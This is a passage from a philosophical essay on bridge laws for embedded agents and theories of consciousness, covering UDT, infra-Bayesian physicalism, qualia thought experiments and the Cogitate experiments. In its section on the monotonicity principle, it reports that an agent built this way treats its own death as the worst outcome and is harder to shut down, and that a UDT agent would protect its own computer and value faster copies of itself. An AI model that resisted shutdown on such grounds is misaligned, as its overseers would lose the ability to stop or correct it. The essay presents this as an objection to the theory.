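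R1 still needs a way to tell that World 2 would send "blue" to its program, since a physical description doesn't label any chip as R1's. A defender of UDT proposed one in the comments under *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, the post before *The Problem with AIXI* in Bensinger's series. By Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, so we can predict that no physical computer searching for a solution will find one. The output of a decision algorithm is also a mathematical fact, and it has consequences wherever a physical system runs the algorithm. An agent can ask what would happen in each world if its algorithm gave output X on input Y. The defender concluded that such an agent needs no special bridge hypotheses about agents and their experiences, because any intelligent machine must be able to use mathematics to predict physical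 systems.

Another commenter described this search as theorem proving. R1 would look for proofs of statements such as "If my program turns right on 'blue', World 3 yields 1 point." Nobody has to tell R1 where its program runs in World 3, because the proof would work through the physics of the chip. The same method would work if a Game of Life grid, starting from a simple pattern, eventually produced a structure that computed R1's program.

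According to a further comment, an agent of this kind would treat an anvil differently than AIXI would. It would find that if it dropped the anvil on its own computer, far less in the world would depend on its later outputs, and it would avoid this unless its preferences were very strange. It could also see the value of building a faster version of itself.

A critic in the same thread agreed that UDT might answer part of the question about bridges but listed several things it leaves open:

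- which worlds the agent should consider, and with what weights
- how it identifies the processes in those worlds that are computationally equivalent to itself
- how it reasons with a model far smaller than the world, without simulating every atom
- how it modifies itself, given that it consists of physical parts

The defender agreed about the weights but thought a good theory of logical uncertainty might settle much of the rest. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical facts that a reasoner hasn't worked out, such as a distant digit of pi. Designers of general AI need such a theory anyway, so the defender considered bridging solved if it could be reduced to this problem. The critic replied that UDT had possibly reduced one aspect of one aspect of a large problem to another unsolved problem. Bensinger added that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier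 or we learn something from it.

The two also disagreed about sensors. The defender imagined a preprocessor that puts all sensory data into a fixed digital format before UDT chooses an action. The critic asked what would happen if someone added a new sensor. A machine that could revise its bridge hypotheses might learn to treat any event in its memory as an observation, whereas UDT's equation starts with a fixed set of possible inputs.

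The defender seems right that bridging can become a mathematical question. If R1 knows its own program and has an exact description of a chip, it needs no extra law of nature to settle whether the chip runs the program. But real chips make errors, so R1 would also need to know how closely a process must match the program to count as running it. UDT doesn't supply that standard, so the dispute about implementation returns.

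Theorem proving also creates a difficulty. Suppose R1 proves that it will turn right. In ordinary logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so R1 can also prove both "If I turn left, I gain a million points" and "If I turn left, I lose a million points." It needs some other way to work out what would follow from a choice it won't make. The critic doubted that existing research had supplied one.

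Refusing to update has odd effects too. In a standard example, an engineer tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks R1 for 10 units of charge. If it lands tails, she gives R1 100 units if she works out that it would have agreed to the request on heads. Agreeing gains R1 an average of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 units, so it hands over the 10 units even when it knows that the coin landed heads and it will get nothing back.

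The weights don't have to be probabilities. One commenter noted that a UDT agent could not care about worlds that break the probability rule of quantum mechanics. World 3's weight of 0.5 might then measure how much R1 cares about World 3 instead of how likely that world is. When someone asked what would happen if physicists discovered parts inside the particles in the agent's models, another commenter mentioned Dai's suggestion that the agent consider every mathematical structure, but admitted that this makes it hard to specify what the agent should want.

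UDT can therefore specify what R1 should do if it receives "blue" without assigning a probability to that input. It avoids separate bridge hypotheses partly by not making the prediction they were meant to support.

### Which programs does the universe run?

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) keeps the aim of learning from experience. Kosoy uses "bridge rules" for everything one must add to physics to obtain an agent's observations, including the pointer and the reader program. She told Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that the size of these rules should make us suspicious. We prefer simple hypotheses because we expect the laws of nature to be simple, but the full hypothesis that an agent like AIXI has to learn is not simple.

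Her main example is a towel that lands on a robot's camera and turns every pixel black. "All the pixels are black" is a very short description in terms of camera data, so AIXI needs few extra bits to encode the hypothesis that physics works normally until all the pixels go black, after which a constant of nature changes. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis because a towel on a camera is a complicated arrangement of matter with no special place in physics.

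Kosoy also says that theories about what happened before an agent existed, such as evolution, make no sense to an agent that describes everything in terms of its own data. This seems too strong, since a program inside AIXI could simulate the evolution of AIXI's makers before reading AIXI's camera. But AIXI assumes its own existence, so it does not favor a theory for explaining that existence.

An infra-Bayesian agent represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian uses. It judges each action by its average result under the distribution least favourable to that action, then chooses the action with the best such result. If the agent has no idea how likely rain is, which is called Knightian uncertainty, the set can include every chance of rain from 0 to 1.

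An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can be incomplete. This matters for a reasoner that is part of the world and can't hold a full description of it. Kosoy's example is a sequence whose even-numbered bits follow a rule and whose odd-numbered bits fit none of the reasoner's hypotheses. A Bayesian reasoner may never learn the rule for the even bits, because its bad predictions about the odd bits distort the comparison between hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian reasoner can have a hypothesis that covers only the even bits.

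In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and the outputs of programs. For instance, a reasoner may not know what number a program will output but still believe that a certain screen will show it. They define the universe as running a program if and only if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different.

### The bridge transform, with two programs

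The bridge transform turns a hypothesis of this kind into a belief about which computations the universe runs. Let Γ be the set of all ways of assigning outputs to programs, and let Φ be the set of possible physical states. A hypothesis Θ is a set of weightings of pairs (y, x), where y is in Γ and x is in Φ. The weights in each weighting are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. Θ must be convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and closed, and reducing the weights in any member must give another member.

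The transform adds a third item, α, which is the set of assignments in Γ that the physical facts leave open. A weighting θ of triples (y, α, x) belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y is in α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, delete the weight wherever s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The resulting weighting of pairs must belong to Θ.

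Roughly, the second condition means that the physical state will still fit the hypothesis if we change the mathematical facts in any way that stays within α.

Suppose program p outputs 0 if the millionth digit of pi is even and 1 if it is odd, and program q does the same for the two-millionth digit. The reasoner knows neither output. Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11, with p's output written first. The only physical fact is the number on a screen, which always equals p's output under the hypothesis. The reasoner is otherwise completely uncertain.

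If the screen shows 0, the hypothesis allows 00 and 01. Could α also contain 10? If it did, we could choose a function s that turns every assignment into 10. We would then have p outputting 1 while the screen shows 0, which the hypothesis rules out. So α can contain only assignments that match the screen:

| True outputs, y | Screen, x | Possible sets α |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | {00} or {00, 01} |
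| 01 | 0 | {01} or {00, 01} |
| 10 | 1 | {10} or {10, 11} |
| 11 | 1 | {11} or {10, 11} |

In every row, all members of α agree about p, so the universe definitely runs p. They may disagree about q, so the universe might not run q.

A faulty screen gives an intermediate result. If it shows p's output with probability 0.9 and the wrong number with probability 0.1, it is equivalent to a screen that copies p's output with probability 0.8 and otherwise shows a random number. Half of those random numbers are right, which gives 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The transform then gives a probability of at most 0.2 that the universe isn't running p.

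The example also shows why the theory needs Knightian uncertainty. If the reasoner already knew that both digits were even, its hypothesis would allow only 00, so α would have to be {00}. The universe would then count as running q even though nothing on the screen depends on q. Kosoy compares this to asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, to which the answer is always yes.

This definition excludes Putnam's rock. To match the rock's states to a program, someone first has to know what the program does. To a reasoner who doesn't know p's output, the rock looks the same whether p gives 0 or 1, so the rock doesn't run p. But a printed sheet that shows p's answer counts as running p, just as the screen does, whatever process put the number there. Chalmers's definition would exclude the sheet because it requires the right parts to affect one another.

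### Finding oneself by one's own program

An agent can apply the same test to itself. It can get a copy of its own source code through a standard trick called quining. This code takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. In Kosoy's example, the agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers two possible outputs of its program when the input is the red room: lifting the left hand and lifting the right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe runs the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

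The agent's code is the pointer here, and the bridge transform replaces much of what the reader program did. A hypothesis no longer needs extra bits to locate R1, but it must still link physical states to the outputs of programs. Filan asked how hard it is to specify those links. Kosoy replied that the agent starts with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but allows many different links or none, and uses evidence to narrow them down. Part of the old bridge hypothesis therefore seems to remain inside the new one, as revisable beliefs about which physical states go with which computations. The advantage is that the same kind of link covers every program, including the agent's.

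The number of copies makes no difference in Kosoy's theory. She imagines two servers in separate rooms running the same AI, which look like two copies. We can move them into one room, then replace them with a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. It is hard to say when the two copies became one. On her view, the universe either runs the program on a given input or doesn't, or does so with some probability. This avoids UDASSA's strange result that easily located observers count for more, but it also means a billion robots seeing red have no more weight than one.

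Kosoy and Appel assume that value depends on computations. An agent that wants diamonds would care whether the universe runs simulations of the physics that defines diamonds, so a computer running such a simulation would presumably count as containing diamonds. Because this assumption is built into the design, the success of such an agent wouldn't be evidence against the physical-property view.

They also depart from UDT in how they treat memory. A UDT agent takes responsibility for every copy of its program, including any that someone starts with false memories. Such an agent can't safely learn from its memories, because it can't assume that the events it remembers happened. Kosoy and Appel's agent takes responsibility for an action only if the universe also ran its program at each earlier step of the history it remembers.

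So far, the case for the theory rests more on its mathematical properties than on performance. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel proved basic results about the transform for finite sets, but did not prove that an agent using it would learn faster than one with bridge rules.

### Why more computation could never be worse

The transform can show that the universe runs a program, but it can never show that the universe doesn't. In the table, q might be running in every row. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small process that depends on q.

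Combined with worst-case reasoning, this can leave a machine with no reason to avoid building hardware that simulates a person in pain. Suppose q is such a simulation, and the designers assign a loss of 10 if q runs and 0 if it doesn't. If the machine builds the hardware for q, the loss is 10. If it doesn't, q might still be running somewhere, so the worst-case loss is also 10.

Now suppose q simulates a happy life, and the loss is 10 if q doesn't run and 0 if it does. Building the hardware guarantees a loss of 0, while the worst case without it is 10, so the machine builds it.

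The general rule, called the monotonicity principle, is that the loss L(y, α) must be no greater than L(y, α′) whenever α is a subset of α′. A smaller α means that physics determines more facts about computations, so under this rule running more computations never increases the loss. If designers give the machine a loss function that breaks the rule, the machine will behave as if it had a different loss function that obeys the rule.

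For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. For an agent with wider concerns, destroying everything that matters is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world full of suffering does no harm. Most people would disagree, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. A year later, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

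She and Appel had considered several responses. One was that people may not be perfect physicalists, since there was no evolutionary need for them to be. Another was that an agent might never be certain that death is the end, in which case the chance of an afterlife would make death better than the worst outcome. They also considered accepting the principle along with its strange consequences.

A simple mathematical repair is to assume that the universe runs only the computations it has to. In the table, this would leave {00, 01} as the only set for the first row, and the machine could then prefer a world without the simulated pain. But learning about the fine structure of the world could then reveal computations that the agent had assumed weren't there, instead of only narrowing its uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn. A later version of infra-Bayesian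 physicalism does without the monotonicity principle, so describing agents as parts of the world doesn't require it.

### Recognising an agent by what it does

Treutlein (2017) shared Caspar Oesterheld's behaviourist proposal on the AI Alignment Forum in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*. The proposal is to find an agent in a world by its input-output behaviour, ignoring how the process works inside.

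Suppose R1's program sorts its deliveries by distance. It could insert each new delivery at the right place in a list, or it could split the list in half, sort each half and merge the results. The two methods go through different internal states but always produce the same order. They count as the same under a behaviourist test, so R1 could recognise itself in a robot that uses the other method.

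This result makes sense for decision-making. If R1 knows that another machine will always give the same output as its own program, it should take into account what both machines will do, because their internal differences don't affect the deliveries.

A behaviourist bridge is less convincing as a theory of experience. A table that lists the right action for every possible series of inputs would behave exactly like R1's program, though it would be too large to build. If each input is 8 bits long, a table for series of ten inputs needs 2^80 entries, or about a million billion billion. A behaviourist bridge would assign the table and the program the same experience because their behaviour is identical. Many computationalists would deny that the experience is the same, because looking up an entry is a different computation from running the program.

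The test also needs to specify which behaviour to compare. If only R1's actual output counts, a broken sign that always points left matches R1 whenever R1 turns left. Comparing outputs over many possible inputs excludes the sign, but then someone has to decide which physical events count as inputs and outputs. R1's command to turn left is a pattern of voltages, while another machine might send the same command as a pulse of light. The test therefore still needs a bridge for the agent's inputs and outputs, even if nobody has to interpret what happens inside.

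### Starting from the observer

The physicist Markus Müller developed algorithmic idealism from *Law without law*. He starts with an observer's current state, rather than with the world as is usual, and postulates that algorithmic probability gives the chances of each possible next state. He doesn't assume a physical world or a location in it.

In a simple version of Müller's theory, an observer's state is a string x that grows by one bit at each moment, and the chance that the next bit is a 1 is Solomonoff's ratio, M(x1)/M(x). Müller takes M to give the actual chances, whereas a reasoner who uses Solomonoff induction normally treats M as its beliefs about a world with its own laws, and those beliefs can be wrong.

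Why would such an observer seem to live in an orderly world? Consider a process μ that gives a computable probability to every string, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates those probabilities. Up to a constant that depends on the machine,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

so M never gives a string less than a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. Ray Solomonoff proved that if μ produces the bits, the expected squared errors in M's predictions add up to at most K(μ) × (ln 2)/2, however long the sequence runs. For a process of 1,000 bits, the total is about 347. Since the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

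Müller uses mathematics of this kind to show that, in the long run, it will look to observers as if they inhabit an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. Such a world is a compact way to describe the pattern of an observer's states. On his account, the external world follows from the theory without being assumed.

Müller argues that his theory removes a puzzle in cosmology about Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance out of random matter, with false memories. Some theories predict far more of these than ordinary brains, which seems to make it likely that each of us is one. In Müller's theory, the chances of what a person experiences next depend only on their present state, so the number of brains of each kind doesn't matter.

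The towel is a bigger problem here than it was for AIXI. A program that follows ordinary physics for a million steps and then does something else usually needs about 20 extra bits to specify when to change, so it has only about a millionth of the weight. But if the change comes when all the pixels go black, the program may need far fewer extra bits. Later data can correct AIXI's mistake about the towel. But if M gives the actual chances, there is a real chance that covering a camera, or closing one's eyes, will be followed by something physics doesn't predict.

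The choice of universal machine also matters more here than it does for beliefs, since data can bring beliefs based on different machines into agreement. If M gives the chances themselves, different machines assign different chances to an observer's future, at least in the short run, and something has to make one set of chances correct. A realist could add that when the programs with the most weight simulate a physical world, it is simpler to believe in that world.

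A further difficulty is that two sets of probabilities for another person can disagree. When Alice watches Bob, she can predict his behaviour using the laws of the world she has inferred. The chances of what Bob will experience come from algorithmic probability applied to his own state. If these differ from Alice's probabilities, Müller calls the Bob she sees a probabilistic zombie. This is different from Chalmers's zombie, which has no experience at all.

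To compare these two sets of chances, we have to specify which observer state goes with Bob's brain. Müller's approach goes from an observer's state to a world that contains brains, so Alice still needs a link from brain to experience, as in a conventional bridge law, if she wants to use a brain scan to predict what Bob will see.

### A copied robot under each design

The differences show up in the case of R1's overnight duplicate. One robot will wake facing a red wall and the other a blue one, and a radio mast makes the robot in the red room 10 bits easier to locate. The four designs give R1 different answers about the morning:

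| Design | Answer for R1 | What happens to the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | An action for "red" and one for "blue", with no odds | Becomes a problem in mathematics |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | The universe runs R1's program on both inputs, with no odds between them | Built in through the bridge transform |
| Oesterheld's proposal | Both robots are R1 if they respond alike to the same inputs | Built in as a test of behaviour |
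| Algorithmic idealism | Red has a chance of about 99.9 per cent, if the shortest programs locate the robots as before | Reversed |

Only Müller's theory gives a probability in answer to "What will I see?", and that probability depends on the mast. The other designs may be right to give none, since both robots will exist and each will see a wall. Kosoy and Appel recognise that someone might still want an answer. They suggest that a reasoner who thinks of itself as separate from the world might have to add a "theory of epiphenomena" to a physicalist hypothesis to predict which of several copies "I" will experience, and this added theory would be a bridge law with a pointer.

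## How a proposed bridge law can be tested

Testing a bridge law means comparing the experience it predicts with the experience that occurs. A person can do this for herself by watching a scan of her own brain while she looks at the sky. For other people, she has to rely on what they say and do, and she can treat "I see blue" as evidence of what someone sees only if she assumes that people who say it usually see blue. That assumption is itself a small bridge law from behaviour to experience, and experimenters adopt it before they test any other.

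Experiments that don't collect reports still rely on an assumption about what the participant experiences, though it is less obvious. Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, describe experiments in which researchers first find an involuntary eye movement that correlates with what people report seeing, and then record only the eye movement. The eye movement is evidence of experience only because of the earlier reports. In other experiments, researchers show a healthy participant a red square and assume that she sees red. Such assumptions cause little trouble in studies of people, whose brains are much alike, but a great deal when two theories disagree about a system with a different kind of brain.

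### Replacing a brain piece by piece

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) tried to settle one such disagreement with thought experiments. He defends the principle of organizational invariance, according to which systems with the same fine-grained functional organization always have the same sort of experience. To specify an organization, we list a system's parts, the possible states of each part, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on inputs. The list must be detailed enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, it would probably be enough to treat each neuron as a part, and silicon chips could in principle follow the same rules.

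Opponents of the principle think that a silicon duplicate of a person might have no experience, or might see blue where the person sees red. Philosophers call these possibilities absent and inverted qualia, "qualia" being their word for the qualities of experience. Ned Block found it bizarre that the population of China could have a group mind if people organized themselves to do the work of neurons. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre for a hundred billion neurons to produce a mind, and yet they do. To get past this exchange of intuitions, he imagines changing a person into the duplicate gradually:

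1. Suppose that the silicon duplicate has no experience.
2. Surgeons replace the person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input as the neurons did. Her organization and behaviour stay the same throughout, and she ends up like the duplicate.
3. Her experience must have stopped along the way, either all at once or gradually.
4. If it stopped all at once, the loss of a single neuron wiped out everything she saw and heard. The law linking brains to experience would then contain a sudden jump, unlike any known fundamental law.
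5. If it faded, there was a stage at which she watched a basketball game and saw the players' bright red uniforms as pale pink. She still said that they looked bright red, and believed it.
6. At that stage she was conscious and reasoning normally but wrong about nearly everything she experienced. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the duplicate must be conscious.

In John Searle's earlier version of the middle stage, the patient realises that she is going blind and tries to cry out, but hears her own voice say that she sees a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in her head could amount to this realisation, because her remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle would hardly want to say that the chips are having the new thoughts. So if her experience faded, she would misreport it sincerely.

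A supporter of the physical-property view can accept that. If judgments depend on organization and experience depends on some other property, surgery that changes only that property should leave a person sincerely mistaken about their experience. Chalmers objects that conscious beings generally judge their own experiences correctly unless their reasoning is impaired, as it is in blind people who insist that they can see. But all the conscious beings we know of have brains made of living cells, so their reliability is weak evidence about a person whose brain is half silicon.

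Mogensen, in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, appeals instead to vagueness. If consciousness has borderline cases, there may be stages of the replacement when there is no definite answer to whether she is conscious. Chalmers accepts that there is a continuum and objects to what the middle of it would be like, so he denies that his argument is like the paradox of removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time. But he has to assume that being in the middle would be like something definite.

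The fading argument doesn't exclude inverted qualia. Someone halfway between seeing red and seeing blue might see purple, and still be right about which objects match. For this case, Chalmers considers versions of the person with 10 per cent of her brain replaced, then 20 per cent, and so on. The change from red to blue is too large to divide into ten unnoticeable steps, so two neighbouring versions must have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons build a silicon copy of the tenth of the brain in which these two differ, and install it in the first of them beside the neural original, with a switch that puts either circuit in control. When they flip the switch back and forth, the apple on her desk looks red, then blue, then red again. Her organization is the same in both positions, so she carries on as usual while the colours "dance", and notices nothing even if she is paying full attention.

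Chalmers considers this even harder to believe than fading. He adds that if such details could alter experience, our own colours might be dancing now, because the molecules in our brains change constantly. A field theorist could answer that a field pattern may stay steady while molecules come and go. Her failure to notice is also less strange than it seems, because to notice a change she has to compare the colour she sees with one she remembers. If the new circuit supplies both, the remembered apple changes colour too. *Let's dance! The equivocation in Chalmers' dancing qualia argument* (1998) goes further and claims that the argument contains a gap that nobody can close.

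Chalmers thinks both arguments make the principle plausible but admits that they don't prove it. Even if they succeed, they allow tiny differences in experience, such as between neighbouring shades of red, because nobody would expect to notice them.

### Why both sides expect the same report

Surgeons could in principle carry out the switch experiment on Chalmers. He sees no point in it, because we already know that he would report a constant red. He still thinks that people would find it hard to dispute his report as evidence for organizational invariance.

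The patient's report that the apple is "still red" would be no evidence against the physical-property view, because both sides are sure he would say it. Computationalists expect the report because they think his experience hasn't changed, and their opponents expect it because the processes that produce speech haven't changed. If he said instead that the apple was turning blue, that would mean the chips had failed to function as the neurons did, so the experiment wouldn't have tested the principle.

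The patient can't settle the matter privately, either. Whatever she concludes, remembers or writes in her diary belongs to her organization, and both sides agree about that. Chalmers holds that simply having an experience gives a person evidence, so she might have evidence of blue, but she couldn't form a belief that reflected it. So supporters of the physical-property view turn to arguments from simplicity.

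Ordinary brains allow some tests. If someone claims that a certain pattern in the field around a person's neurons is the experience of blue, finding the same pattern in people who say they see yellow is evidence against the claim. A claim about a particular computation can fail in the same way. But when a person looks from the sky to a lemon, her neural computations, the field around her neurons and her report all change together, so a computational theory may fit the evidence as well as a successful field theory does.

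### When the prediction and the report come apart

In Kleiner and Hoel's general account of an experiment, each data set, o, consists of internal data and report data. The theory takes the internal data, such as a brain scan, and returns pred(o), the set of experiences it allows. The experimenters infer an experience, inf(o), from the report data. The theory fails if inf(o) isn't in pred(o). Without report data, a theory that predicts from a scan that someone is seeing a cat can't fail, because nobody can check whether she is really seeing a dog.

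Now suppose we replace the system with another that gives the same reports but works differently inside. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to phi, a measure of how much a system's parts influence one another as a whole. A network with signals that loop back can have a phi above zero, while a network with signals that only travel forward has a phi of zero. In 2019 Doerig and colleagues pointed out that anyone can "unfold" a looping network into a forward-only one with the same outputs. If both networks report blue, IIT is in difficulty:

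| Network | Report | Inferred experience | Predicted experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | "Blue" | Blue | Blue |
| Forward-only | "Blue" | Blue | None |

Either the theory or the experimenters are wrong about the second network. Kleiner and Hoel extend the point to every theory that makes at least two incompatible predictions. They call the internal data and the report data independent if any internal data could occur with any report. They prove that if the two are independent, either every inference from a report is wrong or the theory is already false. Their examples of possible replacements include Turing machines and AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, but neural networks are enough, because they can approximate any given function.

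A theorist could avoid this result by making it impossible for the internal data to vary while the reports stay the same. For example, a theory could count people as conscious of exactly what they can report. No replacement system could contradict such a theory, but neither could any other evidence. Kleiner and Hoel call the data strictly dependent if there is a function f that gives the internal data from the report data in every conceivable case. They prove that a theory which implies strict dependence is either already false or impossible to falsify. An experimenter could work out every possible pairing of internal data and reports before testing anyone, so the experiment would add nothing. Behaviourism, the view that being conscious is just behaving in certain ways, has this defect. Kleiner and Hoel think that some versions of global workspace theory, which equates consciousness with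 information that is available throughout the brain, arguably have it too.

They also explain why their argument doesn't undermine other sciences. A physicist can measure the motion of molecules with one instrument and temperature with another, whereas the scan and the report come from the same brain. An identity theorist has reason to reject this contrast, because if temperature is mean kinetic energy, a thermometer's reading also depends on the molecules. Likewise, if seeing blue is a brain process that makes people say "blue", those reports depend on the experience just as a thermometer's reading depends on temperature. A network that said "blue" without that process would be like Yudkowsky's stuck thermometer, and its report wouldn't count against the theory.

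The strictest form of this reply is to trust only human reports. Kleiner and Hoel object that a theory could then deny that an octopus feels pain, no matter how strongly its behaviour suggested pain. They add that experimenters may be able to change a person's brain activity, for instance with magnetic pulses, without changing the report. A milder rule would give a report less weight if we knew that the system could produce it without whatever matters for experience. This rule seems right, but we could apply it only if we already knew what matters for experience, which the test was meant to establish.

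Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, finds a gap in the proof, because different internal data don't always lead to different predictions. He borrows an example of two tollbooth circuits that step through the same cycle of eight states, one with feedback and one without. State 100 in one circuit has the same place in the cycle as state 111 in the other. IIT treats the circuits differently, but a theory based only on the abstract cycle makes the same prediction for both, so replacing one with the other can't falsify it.

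Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, tries to close this gap by comparing a system's program with the shortest program that produces the same behaviour. Suppose a brain or machine runs a program N that computes a function f from inputs to outputs, and K(f) is the shortest program that computes f. If a theory makes different predictions for N and K(f), we can replace N with K(f), and the reports stay the same but the prediction becomes wrong. If a theory always makes the same prediction for both, its predictions depend only on f, the system's behaviour, and no experiment can test it. Ganesh's theories seem to be untestable in this way, because he assumes that two networks with the same inputs and outputs must share the same abstract states. A computationalist who thinks it matters which program produces the behaviour can avoid Hoel's conclusion only by distrusting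 some systems' reports.

Hoel argues that theories based on continual learning avoid both failures, because a fixed network that may give the same answers as a person today will stop matching her once she learns something new. He also argues that current language models aren't conscious, because no testable theory could imply that they are. But this assumes that the true theory is testable. If the scenarios in Chalmers's thought experiments are possible, the true bridge law might be one that we couldn't distinguish from its rivals using any report.

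Kleiner and Hoel mention another way out. If experience changes what neurons do in ways that physics alone wouldn't predict, experimenters could look for those changes directly. Only someone who denies that physical causes are enough to produce behaviour can hope for this kind of test, and Chalmers and most physicalists don't deny it.

### Two theories and 256 people

Neuroscientists mostly study people rather than replacement systems, looking for the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that goes with particular experiences. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), by Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, describes a test by the Cogitate Consortium, which brought together supporters of two rival theories and neutral researchers. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) attributes consciousness to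 a burst of activity, called ignition, that broadcasts information widely. Its supporters gave a leading role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Supporters of IIT expected phi to be highest in a "hot zone" towards the back.

Both camps agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure before neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letter shapes. Each image faced left, right or forward and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to respond only to two rare targets in each block, so they saw most images clearly without having to report them. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and recorded magnetic fields outside the heads of 102 others. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

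| Question | IIT | GNWT |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person sees? | At the back. They could read both the kind of image and its orientation there. | In the prefrontal cortex. They could read the kind of image but found almost no trace of its orientation. |
| How does the activity last? | For as long as the image. Some activity did, but information about orientation did not. | In bursts when the image appears and disappears. They found only the first burst. |
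| Which areas act together? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience. They found only brief synchrony. | The prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to particular kinds of image, briefly. The planned measure found no such link, though an exploratory one did. |

The most damaging result for GNWT was the absence of a second burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared. A person's experience clearly changes when a blank screen replaces an image, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although many responded strongly when the same images appeared. The same analysis detected the pattern in some visual areas, so it could have detected it in the prefrontal cortex.

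For IIT, the worst result was the lack of sustained synchrony, because in that theory the connections within a network specify what the person experiences. This failure counts a little less against IIT because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for the test, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Support for IIT's prediction about duration was also weak. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 stayed active for as long as the image was shown.

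Ferrante and colleagues tested the theories' predictions about where consciousness occurs in the brain and how the activity there should behave over time, but not the mathematical core of IIT or the computational core of GNWT. A supporter of either theory could therefore keep its core and apply it to another part of the brain. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson concerns the measurements rather than the theories. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Christof Koch writes that he bet Chalmers a case of wine that scientists would clearly identify the neural correlates of consciousness by June 2023. The contest between the theories didn't settle where they are, so Koch gave Chalmers the wine.

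The consortium also relied on a link from behaviour to experience. It ran a separate experiment with a surprise memory test to check that people had consciously seen the images that weren't part of their task. Remembering a face is good evidence that a person consciously saw it, but only if we assume that people remember what they consciously see. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in mice and non-human primates. Animal experiments could record single neurons, which the human study did not. But mice can't describe what they see, so the researchers will have to assume even more about how behaviour relates to experience.

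Suppose that a later experiment finds brain activity that starts, lasts and ends with every experience of a face. That would help to specify a selection law and perhaps part of a decoding law. Chalmers, who co-wrote the Cogitate paper, could say that a law of nature links the activity to the experience. An identity theorist could say that they are one thing, and other physicalists could say that the physical facts entail the experience. All three would have predicted the same scans and reports. In 1995, Chalmers had already distinguished the "shape" of psychophysical laws, meaning which physical properties go with which experiences, from their "strength", meaning whether the link is necessary or only a law of nature, like gravity. Brain experiments can test claims about shape. Organizational invariance is also a claim about shape, so a dualist and a physicalist can both accept it.

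### Living tissue or functions

People still disagree about which properties a bridge law should mention. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Tononi argued that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. All three doubt that the right computations are enough, but they may disagree about what a bridge law should mention instead. Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Tononi's theory refers to how a system's parts physically affect one another, and researchers can apply it to logic gates as well as neurons.

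The neuroscientist Steve Fleming objects to the sharp line that the article draws between intelligence and consciousness. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) argues that the article defines intelligence so broadly that it covers performing any function. Anything a machine did would then count as more intelligence and never as a sign of consciousness, so the definition would rule out conscious AI before anyone ran an experiment. Fleming would look instead at functions that scientists have linked to human consciousness, such as making information available across the whole mind and judging one's own thoughts. He considers it an open empirical question whether these functions need biology. Even if they do, engineers might still reproduce the relevant biology in silicon.

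Fleming is right that a theory gains nothing from a rule that no behaviour could count against. But his experiments would show only whether a machine can judge its own thoughts without living tissue. To conclude anything about the machine's experience, he would have to assume that this ability goes with experience in silicon as it does in people, which Seth, Block and Tononi doubt. He could avoid the assumption by holding that consciousness consists of such functions, much as biologists came to see life as a set of functions and stopped looking for a vital spark. He suspects that people will come to see consciousness this way, but that change in their idea of what consciousness is would not result from measuring a machine.
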